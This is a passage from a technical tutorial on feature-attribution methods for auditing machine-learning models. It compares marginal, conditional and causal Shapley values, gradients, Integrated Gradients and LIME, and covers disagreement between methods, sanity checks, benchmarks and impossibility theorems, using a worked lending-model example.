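Marginal filling-in avoids these problems by running the model on unusual inputs. Only 10% of the lender's high-income applicants live in the second district, but when only such an applicant's income is known, marginal filling-in places her there half the time. With more features, it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution or off-manifold. The training data contain nothing like them, so the model's accuracy on real cases is little evidence of how it performs on these inputs.

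The effect can be large. Suppose income and postcode agreed for every applicant, and take any model that outputs 10 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. Income's marginal score is then

2.5 + ¼[*f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 1)],

where the first number in each bracket is income and the second is postcode. Everything that separates the score from an even split comes from outputs for people who do not exist. A model with *f*(1, 0) = 0 and *f*(0, 1) = 30 would give income −5 and postcode +10, yet it would match F's prediction for every real applicant.

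Whether the use of unusual inputs counts against marginal values depends on what the auditor wants to know. If she wants to know whether the function uses postcode, the outputs for those inputs are evidence, and they will matter if the population changes. If she wants to explain how the lender treats its current applicants, they are a distraction. A developer could also train a model to behave well on exactly the inputs that an explanation method generates.

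Impossible inputs are easy to recognise in network traffic, because communication protocols forbid many combinations of values. For example, a traffic record cannot have a negative duration or a maximum packet size below the minimum. Ordinary attribution methods can still generate such records. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that flag malicious traffic. They proved that if two models give the same output for every valid input, a method that queries only valid inputs must give both models the same attributions. Methods that also query invalid inputs have no such guarantee.

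El-Mahmoud and colleagues then compared standard and protocol-aware versions of SHAP, LIME and two neural-network methods (Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) on four datasets and three kinds of classifier. For LIME and KernelSHAP, they repaired generated records that broke the rules. For the neural-network methods, they replaced an all-zero baseline with a real training record near the decision threshold.

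The rank correlation between two set-ups' feature rankings averaged 0.366 for the protocol-aware versions and 0.217 for the standard ones, where 1 means identical rankings. The protocol-aware figure was higher on all four datasets, but it is still low. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since many pairs involved different classifiers. Some of the improvement may come from shared baselines. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explained the same network and used the same rule to choose a reference, and their correlation exceeded 0.9 on three datasets.

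In six of twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, standard LIME picked the same top features in every run. In those six cases, the overlap between runs of the protocol-aware version averaged only 0.575. Perfect repeatability therefore doesn't prove that an attribution is right, because repeatability can depend on how the method samples.

The study changed the sampling, the repairs and the baselines together, and did not measure how often the standard methods broke the rules. Its results show that attributions depend heavily on which inputs a method queries, but not how much of the difference comes from impossible traffic.

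### True to the model or true to the data

Aas and others developed conditional values because they thought marginal values could give incorrect explanations when features are correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither choice is right in general. Marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data, and the better choice depends on the application. The paper reports that one value function performed better in a credit risk example and the other in a biological discovery example.

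This settles the dispute about F if the wording is careful. Postcode carries information about F's output, because someone who knows only that an applicant lives in the first district can expect F to give her 9. But it is false to say that postcode contributed 2 points to F's output, if that is meant to describe how F computes its score.

### Adding a causal diagram

Neither version says what would happen if something changed in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace conditioning with intervention:

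*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X*_S = *x*_S)].

The "do" means somebody sets the known features to these values, and any features they influence change in response. Features that cause the known ones keep their usual distribution. Suppose high incomes lead people to live in the first district. Moving someone there would not raise her income, so under F, setting the postcode alone gives 5, and the postcode scores zero. If instead living in the first district leads to better jobs, setting the postcode alone gives 9, and the scores are again 3 and 2.

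The method also divides each score into a direct effect, through the feature's own input to the model, and an indirect effect, through other features. In G, if income influences postcode, income gets 2 points, all of them indirect. Marginal values contain only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues object that, in a bicycle rental example, marginal values therefore give a day at 13°C the same explanation in autumn and in winter, although 13°C is mild for winter and may be cool for autumn.

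Frye and others proposed a different use of causal knowledge in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). They keep conditional filling-in but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. For G, if income influences postcode, only one order remains, so income gets 4 points and postcode gets 1. This gives more credit to the root cause but abandons symmetry. Heskes and colleagues show that declaring one feature a cause of another can change the scores even if the causal link has zero strength.

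Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticised both approaches in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They argue that if a cause must always come first, it can never get credit for its joint effect with a feature it influences, and that setting an effect to its observed value while its cause remains unknown can describe a situation that makes little sense. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the causal diagram as the players.

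All these methods need a causal diagram, and the lender's data cannot supply one. The table in which income and postcode agree for 90% of applicants is compatible with an arrow in either direction, or with a common cause such as family wealth. The choice changes the applicant's scores as follows:

| Value function | F: income, postcode | G: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference: low income, second district | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
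| Single reference: low income, first district | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Marginal | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Conditional | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Causal: income influences postcode | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Causal: postcode influences income | 3, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Causal: common cause only | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

### What people do with the different versions

An auditor might hope to choose the value function that people find most useful. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with eight value functions, including marginal and conditional ones, baselines of all zeros and of average values, and a "joint-marginal" version that draws every missing feature separately. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using data on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. They saw a risk score and, except in a control condition,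 a chart of the four features with the largest attribution scores. They then judged whether the case was risky, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The screen design was the same for every value function.

No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as large with conditional values, 1.55 times with a counterfactual version and 1.49 times with the average-value baseline. Participants found joint-marginal explanations the clearest and the all-zero baseline the most confusing. Standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations participants found clear. Participants were less confident when the scores were concentrated on a few features.

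Higher confidence without higher accuracy is worrying, but the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For conditional values the odds ratio was 0.99 with a standard error of 0.19, which is consistent with a moderate benefit or harm. Approximation error also weakens the comparison between marginal and conditional values. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate each kind of Shapley value quickly, and these picked the correct top feature in about 80% of cases for marginal values but only 63% for conditional ones, so participants often saw a conditional chart with the wrong feature at the top. Participants were also judging individual cases. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcode has a different task, and even a clear chart may not show whether it does.

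### Choosing a version and recording it

An auditor should choose the value function to suit the audit question. To find out whether a trained model uses postcode, she should use marginal values, because a nonzero exact score proves that it does. If postcode is closely related to other features, she should also check how many of the filled-in inputs resemble real cases before she interprets the size of the score. To explain why one applicant scored lower than another, she should use the second applicant as the only reference.

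Conditional values suit questions about what a feature reveals about the output, including through other features. They may point to disparities between groups, but the average F scores in the two districts (9 and 1) show such a disparity more directly. To find the effect of a real change, such as moving house, she needs causal values and evidence from outside the model to support the causal diagram.

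The auditor should compute both marginal and conditional values when she can. They differ only if features are related, so a large gap is a sign that the choice between them matters. For F, the comparison shows that postcode's 2 points come entirely from its correlation with income.

The report should then state what the analyst chose. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this. The first three items cover the question: the model and the exact output, the definition and display of the features, and the baseline. The next four cover the method: the value function, the path or the sampling of coalitions, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error and random seeds. The last three cover the evidence: whether the attributions change when she randomises the model's weights or the training labels, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the failures to expect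 in that setting.

One example entry covers a credit model with 14 features, explained by TreeSHAP with absent features filled in marginally from 1,000 reference records. The entry includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It also reports no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, but the choice of reference records can still introduce some.

Writing down the rule for filling in missing values is safer than relying on a label such as "interventional", which usually means marginal values but could suggest causal ones. For the applicant under F, the entry could read: "Missing values were drawn from all applicants, regardless of the known values. The calculation was exact, and the baseline output was 5. The attributions were 5 for income and 0 for postcode. With conditional filling-in, they were 3 for income and 2 for postcode. Income and postcode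 agree for 90% of applicants."

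## Using gradients or a local surrogate model instead

Shapley attributions require a model run for every feature in each sampled ordering, so they take a lot of computation for an image with 10,000 pixels. Gradient methods take less because they can compute the slope of a neural network's output with respect to every input at once. Surrogate methods such as LIME need only query access to the model.

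### The plain gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature:

*g*ⱼ(*x*) = ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ.

Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when feature *j* changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Neural-network software calculates all the slopes in one backward pass through the network (backpropagation), which takes about as long as a few predictions but requires access to the model's weights. An auditor who can only query the model can estimate the slopes by changing each feature slightly in turn. This takes *d* + 1 queries and fails if the lender rounds the scores.

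Model F, which outputs 10·X₁, has a slope of 10 for income and 0 for postcode. These slopes are in points per unit of the feature, so analysts often multiply each one by the feature's distance from a baseline. With a baseline of zero, the result is called "gradient × input". For a linear model with average feature values as the baseline, the product equals the marginal Shapley value, so income again gets 5 under F.

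A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*),

which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. A lender's model might treat income like this, with extra income counting only up to a cap. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives income no credit, even though an applicant with no income would have scored 0 instead of 1. Researchers call this saturation. The zero is still correct as an answer to a narrower question, since a small change in this applicant's income would not affect her score.

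### SmoothGrad

In image models, the slopes can also be erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed an image too slightly for a person to notice and found that the slopes for a single pixel still fluctuated sharply. Their method averages the gradient over *n* noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradⱼ(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *g*ⱼ(*x* + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is random normal noise with standard deviation σ. They found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of input values worked best, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, because they had no correct maps for comparison, so their results show that SmoothGrad makes clearer pictures but not that the pictures are more accurate.

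SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. In the capped-income example, a noisy copy has a nonzero slope only if the noise lowers *x* from 2 to below 1. With σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, that happens in about 0.6% of copies, so the average slope is only 0.006.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input:

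IGⱼ(*x*) = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ *g*ⱼ(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

In practice, the analyst:

1. Chooses a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Creates *m* inputs at equal steps along the line.
3. Calculates the gradient at each one and averages the results.
4. Multiplies each feature's average slope by its distance from the baseline.
5. Checks that the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), and increases *m* if they don't.

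Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The check in step 5 is informative here, unlike with KernelSHAP. In the capped-income example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives income a score of 1.

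Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, as Shapley values do. Sundararajan and colleagues add two requirements, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The plain gradient fails this requirement at the income cap. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if they are built differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass a prediction backwards through the network by special rules, fail this second requirement. With these methods, postcode's score could change when a developer reorganised the network, even if every applicant's output stayed the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*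 (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance.

Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Averaging over several paths can also do this. Shapley values with a fixed baseline, for example, average over every path that changes one feature at a time.

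### Two complete methods with different scores

The scores can differ because the paths differ. For example, the output of *f* = *x*₁·*x*₂² rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1), so both methods must divide a total of 1 between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

Along the straight line, both features equal α. The slope for *x*₁ is *x*₂² = α², which integrates to 1/3. The slope for *x*₂ is 2*x*₁*x*₂ = 2α², which integrates to 2/3. For the Shapley values, the output stays at 0 until both features have changed, so the feature that changes second is credited with the full increase of 1. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

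The Shapley calculation uses only the outputs at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where *x*₁·*x*₂² and *x*₁·*x*₂ are equal. Integrated Gradients also uses inputs between the corners, so it attributes 1/3 to *x*₁ and 2/3 to *x*₂ for the first formula, but 1/2 to each for the second. If both features are yes-or-no, no real applicant lies between the corners, so the attributions differ even though the two formulas treat every applicant identically. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the formulas differ at inputs such as (0.5, 0.5).

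Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. A lender would use this function to cap a loan at the lower of an income limit and a collateral limit. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the lower limit, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Both sets of attributions sum to the output, so completeness is no reason to prefer either.

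### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works as follows for text and images:

1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing random components.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Weight each copy *z* by its closeness to the original, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
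5. Fit a linear formula *g* with a limited number of components by minimising Σ π(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]², where *z*′ records which components remain in the copy. The coefficients are the attributions.

For tabular data, the software varies the feature values instead of deleting components. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host".

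The analyst has to choose σ, how many copies to make and how to alter the input, and each choice can change the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the formula adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with several random seeds and report how well the linear formula fits the model's outputs, because the coefficients describe the model badly if the fit is poor.

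Local surrogate models have limits even when they fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of image patches can explain the label, because the colour covers the whole picture. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME may sample only a flat part of the function and so miss a saturated feature, just as the gradient does.

### How far the methods disagree

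Some attributions differ only because the methods measure different things. Under F, a low-income applicant scores 0, while the average is 5. Her income's marginal Shapley value is −5, because low income put her below average. The gradient is +10, because more income would raise her score. LIME also gives +10 if it fits a line to income's numerical value. All three values are correct, but they would seem contradictory in a chart that showed them side by side without definitions.

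Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanations conflict in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered disagreements between methods. The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable.

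The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Sampling error can explain little of this disagreement, since the researchers calculated the Shapley values exactly and ran the other sampling methods until their scores settled.

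The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but there was strong disagreement between the two pairs. The first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by a distance, so the disagreement probably comes largely from measuring different quantities.

For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in news articles had the same rank. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both fit linear formulas to the model's outputs for images with patches missing, which helps explain the agreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

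In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. The participants chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Their reasons for choosing a method included its theory, its publication date, its fit with their intuition, and its popularity for tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky in an audit, because the auditor may be looking for behaviour that nobody expected.

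More recently, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, found a similar conflict between SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.43 on those eight. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Eight features are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but an applicant who asked for the main reason for a decision would get a different answer from each method.

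An auditor should check how much each method's results vary between runs before comparing methods. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) repeats SHAP and LIME with different random seeds, and calls a change large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes between repeated runs. It also converts scores to shares of their total size, because the SHAP values are in units of probability and the LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the feature.

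Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is true of the Shapley and Integrated Gradients scores for *x*₁·*x*₂², but some disagreements arise because an explanation was computed with too few samples or a faulty program, and that explanation is wrong.

### Why agreement is not proof

Different methods can give the same misleading result because they share a weakness. As noted earlier, single-reference Shapley values give postcode 0 under model G if the baseline applicant lives in the same district as the applicant being assessed. Integrated Gradients and gradient × distance also give 0, because both multiply a slope by the difference in postcode, which is zero. The plain gradient gives 10, because it does not depend on the baseline.

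A developer can also deliberately make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between the methods to a network's training objective, which lets the developer adjust how much they agree. Agreement on such a network is partly a result of the training, so it gives an auditor only weak evidence that the explanations are accurate.

### Randomising the model as a check

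An explanation that stays the same when the model changes completely cannot describe what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which are attributions displayed as images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after each step. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the other layers' trained weights in place. In a second test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

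The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to make a coarse map of important regions. Guided backpropagation failed. It works like ordinary backpropagation but discards negative values as it passes back through the network's units, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. These pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without a trained model. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, also failed.

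After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a bird's outline was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values, which retains the image's structure. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero after randomising only the last layer. Integrated Gradients therefore passes the test if the analyst keeps the signs, though it can appear to fail if she looks only at the sizes of the scores.

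In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. If an image contains one digit on a blank background, a good map of the trained network highlights the digit, but a map of a random network may highlight it too. They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the sanity check on these tasks.

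In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two further objections. First, pure noise does very well on the test because two random maps have little in common, which gives noisy methods an advantage. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass remains irrelevant however the top layers change, and a faithful map should still show it as irrelevant. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation predicted the effects better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

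Neither group disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Given their objections, the test can warn of a problem with a method but can't rank methods. An auditor can run it on her own model and data, keeping the signs of the attribution scores and randomising every layer. If the scores barely change, she should find out why before relying on them. A larger change shows only that the method responds to the weights.

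### Benchmarks with known answers

Another way to test methods is to build cases where the correct scores are known. *AGOP-IxG*, published in May 2026, uses three artificial classification tasks with 20 features, five or six of which affect the label. In the linear task, the features contribute separately and in proportion to their values. The "sparse" task includes curved relationships and products of features, and the interaction task relies mainly on products. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the correct ones, and the time to explain about 1,000 cases.

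| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered gradient × input | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02–0.1 s |
| SHAP (neural-network version) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 s |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 s |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 15 s |

The paper proposes the filtered method, which suppresses directions in which the gradient is usually small across the training data. It led on this measure in all three tasks, but LIME was better at picking out the most important features in the linear task, and SHAP was better at this by 0.001 in the sparse one. LIME fell from near the top to last when the task was no longer linear.

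The filtered method's lead is less impressive than it looks because the paper takes its correct scores from the formula that generated the labels, not from the trained network. The networks fitted noisy training labels perfectly but reached only about 85% accuracy on new cases in the two nonlinear tasks, so they had probably learned to use some irrelevant features. A method that accurately reported this would score lower. The benchmark also defines a correct score as a slope times a distance from the average, which favours methods that calculate something similar.

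Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoid the first problem by taking the correct scores from the model itself. They used models that add up separate parts, each depending on one or a few features, and compared each part's contribution with the total score the explainer gave its features. SHAP did best on 2,000 artificial models and on every real dataset, often by a wide margin over LIME. Every method became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew. The test gave SHAP some advantage, because exact marginal Shapley values recover each feature's contribution, relative to its average, when the parts do not share features.

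Results are similar for neural networks that analyse molecules. In *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of models with known structure, gradient methods and sampled Shapley values clearly outperformed GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two explanation methods designed for such networks. Those two mostly did no better than chance. Perfect scores were still rare. In one case, Integrated Gradients gave a carbon atom outside the relevant pattern a higher score than an NH₂ group.

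Even a hand-built model does not always have a single correct set of attribution scores. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small test models, defines its correct scores relative to a baseline, so a method that uses a different baseline can be marked down without having made an error. An auditor can use such models to catch software faults if she works out the expected scores for her own baseline.

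### Choosing a method

| Method | What a score measures | Access | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the input | Weights | 1 gradient calculation |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope near the input | Weights | About 50 gradient calculations |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the difference from a baseline | Weights | Usually 20–300 gradient calculations |
| LIME | Coefficient in a fitted linear formula | Queries | Often thousands of queries |
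| Sampled Shapley values | Share of the difference from a baseline | Queries and background rows | *d* + 1 queries per order |

The type of model rules out some methods. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Krishna and colleagues did not apply gradient methods to tree models. For trees, the auditor should use TreeSHAP. For a neural network with thousands of continuous inputs, such as pixels, Integrated Gradients is usually the practical choice if she has the weights, and she should try more than one baseline. For a network with a few yes-or-no inputs, exact Shapley values are feasible to compute and do not depend on the model's outputs at values between yes and no, which real inputs never take.

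An auditor who can only query the model can use KernelSHAP or LIME. KernelSHAP is suited to explaining why an applicant's score differs from a baseline. LIME is reasonable when the auditor wants a rough description of the model near one input and a linear formula fits the model well there.

An auditor can use the plain gradient to check directly whether a small change in income would affect the model's output for a particular applicant. Complete attribution methods cannot answer some local questions of this kind. A nonzero gradient for postcode also proves that the model's output depends on postcode, but a zero gradient may only mean that the function is flat at that point. When two methods give conflicting results for postcode, the auditor can change the postcode and query the model again.

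## What an attribution allows an auditor to conclude about a model's behaviour

An attribution does not reliably predict how a model would respond to a change in a feature, though people often read it that way. A large score for income does not guarantee that a different income would change the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the output would stay the same. Both inferences can fail even in a model with a single feature.

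Suppose the feature *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the auditor wants to explain the prediction at *x* = 0. Because *x* is the only feature, every complete method gives it the same score, which is the prediction minus the average output.

| Model | Output at 0 | Average output | Attribution | Does the output respond to small changes in *x*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) = *x* | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
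| *f*(*x*) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 within 0.2 of the case, 1 elsewhere | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | No |

The models *f*(*x*) = *x* and *f*(*x*) = 0 get the same score, although only *f*(*x*) = *x* responds to the feature. The step model gets −0.8, although it is as flat around this case as *f*(*x*) = 0. All three scores are correct as differences from the average, but they aren't evidence of how the models behave near the case.

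### Attributions as evidence in a test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. They treat the auditor's inference as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor chooses a feature, an input and a distance δ, and states two hypotheses about the output when the feature moves by up to δ in either direction. To look for a spurious feature, such as a watermark in an image, she tests the null hypothesis that the output stays constant against the alternative that it varies by a significant amount. To advise an applicant, she tests whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

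A test is any rule that converts the attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, such as rejecting whenever the score's absolute value exceeds 1. Its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, and its specificity is the probability of keeping a true one. The auditor does not know which model she faces, so each figure must hold for every model that fits the relevant hypothesis. A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A test that rejects at random 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2, and the two add up to 1 for any test that ignores the attribution.

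The theorem states that, for any complete and linear attribution method and any test that uses only its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No such test can guarantee better results than a coin flip. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

The result assumes that at least part of the baseline lies more than δ away from the case, because otherwise the model's behaviour near the case would determine the whole score. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the case and another way further off. Functions made of straight-line pieces are enough, and they can be represented by ordinary neural networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero.

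Suppose medical researchers have models for 100 drugs and want to choose which drugs to take into a clinical trial. For ten of the drugs, the predicted outcome responds to a small change in dose. The researchers want a rule, based on attributions alone, that is guaranteed to catch a responsive drug 80% of the time. Under the theorem, this rule may also select unresponsive drugs 80% of the time. The researchers would then take 80 drugs to trial, of which eight would be responsive, the same proportion as in the original 100.

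### How the proof works

The proof constructs two models that have the same score but behave differently near the case:

1. Take models that add up one function per feature. By linearity, the score for feature *j* depends only on its own function *f*ⱼ. By completeness, the score equals *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) minus the average of *f*ⱼ over the baseline.
2. Choose any behaviour for *f*ⱼ within δ of the case, such as flat, rising or falling.
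3. Adjust *f*ⱼ further away until its average produces the desired score.

In the one-feature example, a fifth of the baseline lies within 0.2 of the case. Suppose a model outputs *x* in that region, where its average is 0, and outputs 1 everywhere else. Its overall average is 0.8, so its score at *x* = 0 is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, the same as the flat step model's. Steep straight lines can replace the jumps, with a small adjustment to keep the overall average at 0.8.

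Any test based on the score alone must treat these two models alike. If it rejects the null hypothesis with probability *p* when the score is −0.8, the sloping model limits its sensitivity to at most *p*, and the flat model limits its specificity to at most 1 − *p*. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple model that it gets wrong.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that have both completeness and linearity, such as marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Later authors have sometimes misreported it. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes it as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist", even though both of these methods have them.

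The theorem does not cover every method. Conditional Shapley values lack the required kind of linearity when features are related. Model F, for example, is the sum of 10·X₁ and a function of postcode that is always zero. On its own, the zero function would give postcode a score of 0, but conditional filling-in gives postcode a score of 2 in Model F. When features are independent, conditional values equal marginal ones and the theorem applies to both, so this exception is not a reason to prefer conditional values. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient or LIME, because they are not complete. An auditor can still use the gradient to answer questions about a small enough neighbourhood, since it is 1 for *f*(*x*) = *x* and 0 for both flat models.

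### Random models and trained networks

The theorem is a worst-case result over a rich class of models. It shows that misleading models exist, but not that an auditor is likely to encounter one.

A simple random model gives a rough estimate of how often an attribution could have the wrong sign for the local trend. Suppose the output changes at one random rate near the applicant and at another over the rest of the distance to a single baseline. The two rates are independent, come from the same distribution, and are as likely to be positive as negative. If the two stretches are equally long, the far one has the larger effect half the time, and in half of those cases its effect has the opposite sign, so the attribution has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. As the far stretch gets longer relative to the near one, it accounts for more of the score, and the error rate approaches one half. These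 figures depend on how the random models are drawn, and trained models are not random functions.

The experiments therefore matter more to an auditor. Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features of each network. They then compared the scores with the correct answers to two questions: whether the output rose or fell with the feature, and whether it was flat or varied. The data included wine quality ratings for the first question and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, for the second.

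The tests of SHAP and Integrated Gradients had true positive and true negative rates close to what random guessing would produce. Some tests were right more than half the time, but guessing can be too when one answer is more common. If the output rises with a feature in 70% of cases, always answering "rises" is right 70% of the time. Neither method did better than guessing that accounts for this imbalance.

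The experiments used ordinary trained neural networks, so an auditor cannot dismiss the theorem as purely theoretical. But they provide little evidence about linear models or small decision trees. They also tested questions about small regions around an input, so they provide little evidence about whether a model uses a feature at all. For questions about a small region, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly instead of relying on attributions.

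### When an explanation rules something out

Bilodeau and colleagues study specific questions that an auditor chooses in advance. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an explanation allows any conclusion at all about the model's outputs for other inputs.

An auditor starts with a class of models she considers possible, given her background knowledge. When she learns the prediction for an applicant, she can discard every model that gives a different prediction. When she learns the explanation, she can also discard every model that would have a different explanation for this applicant.

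An explanation can rule out some models and still tell the auditor almost nothing. The gradient of a decision tree, for instance, is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero for an applicant rules out only trees that split at exactly her feature values. Günther and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, based on which combinations of outputs the remaining models could produce on a random finite sample of other inputs. An explanation is informative if it makes at least one combination impossible for some samples that have a positive probability of being drawn, and uninformative otherwise.

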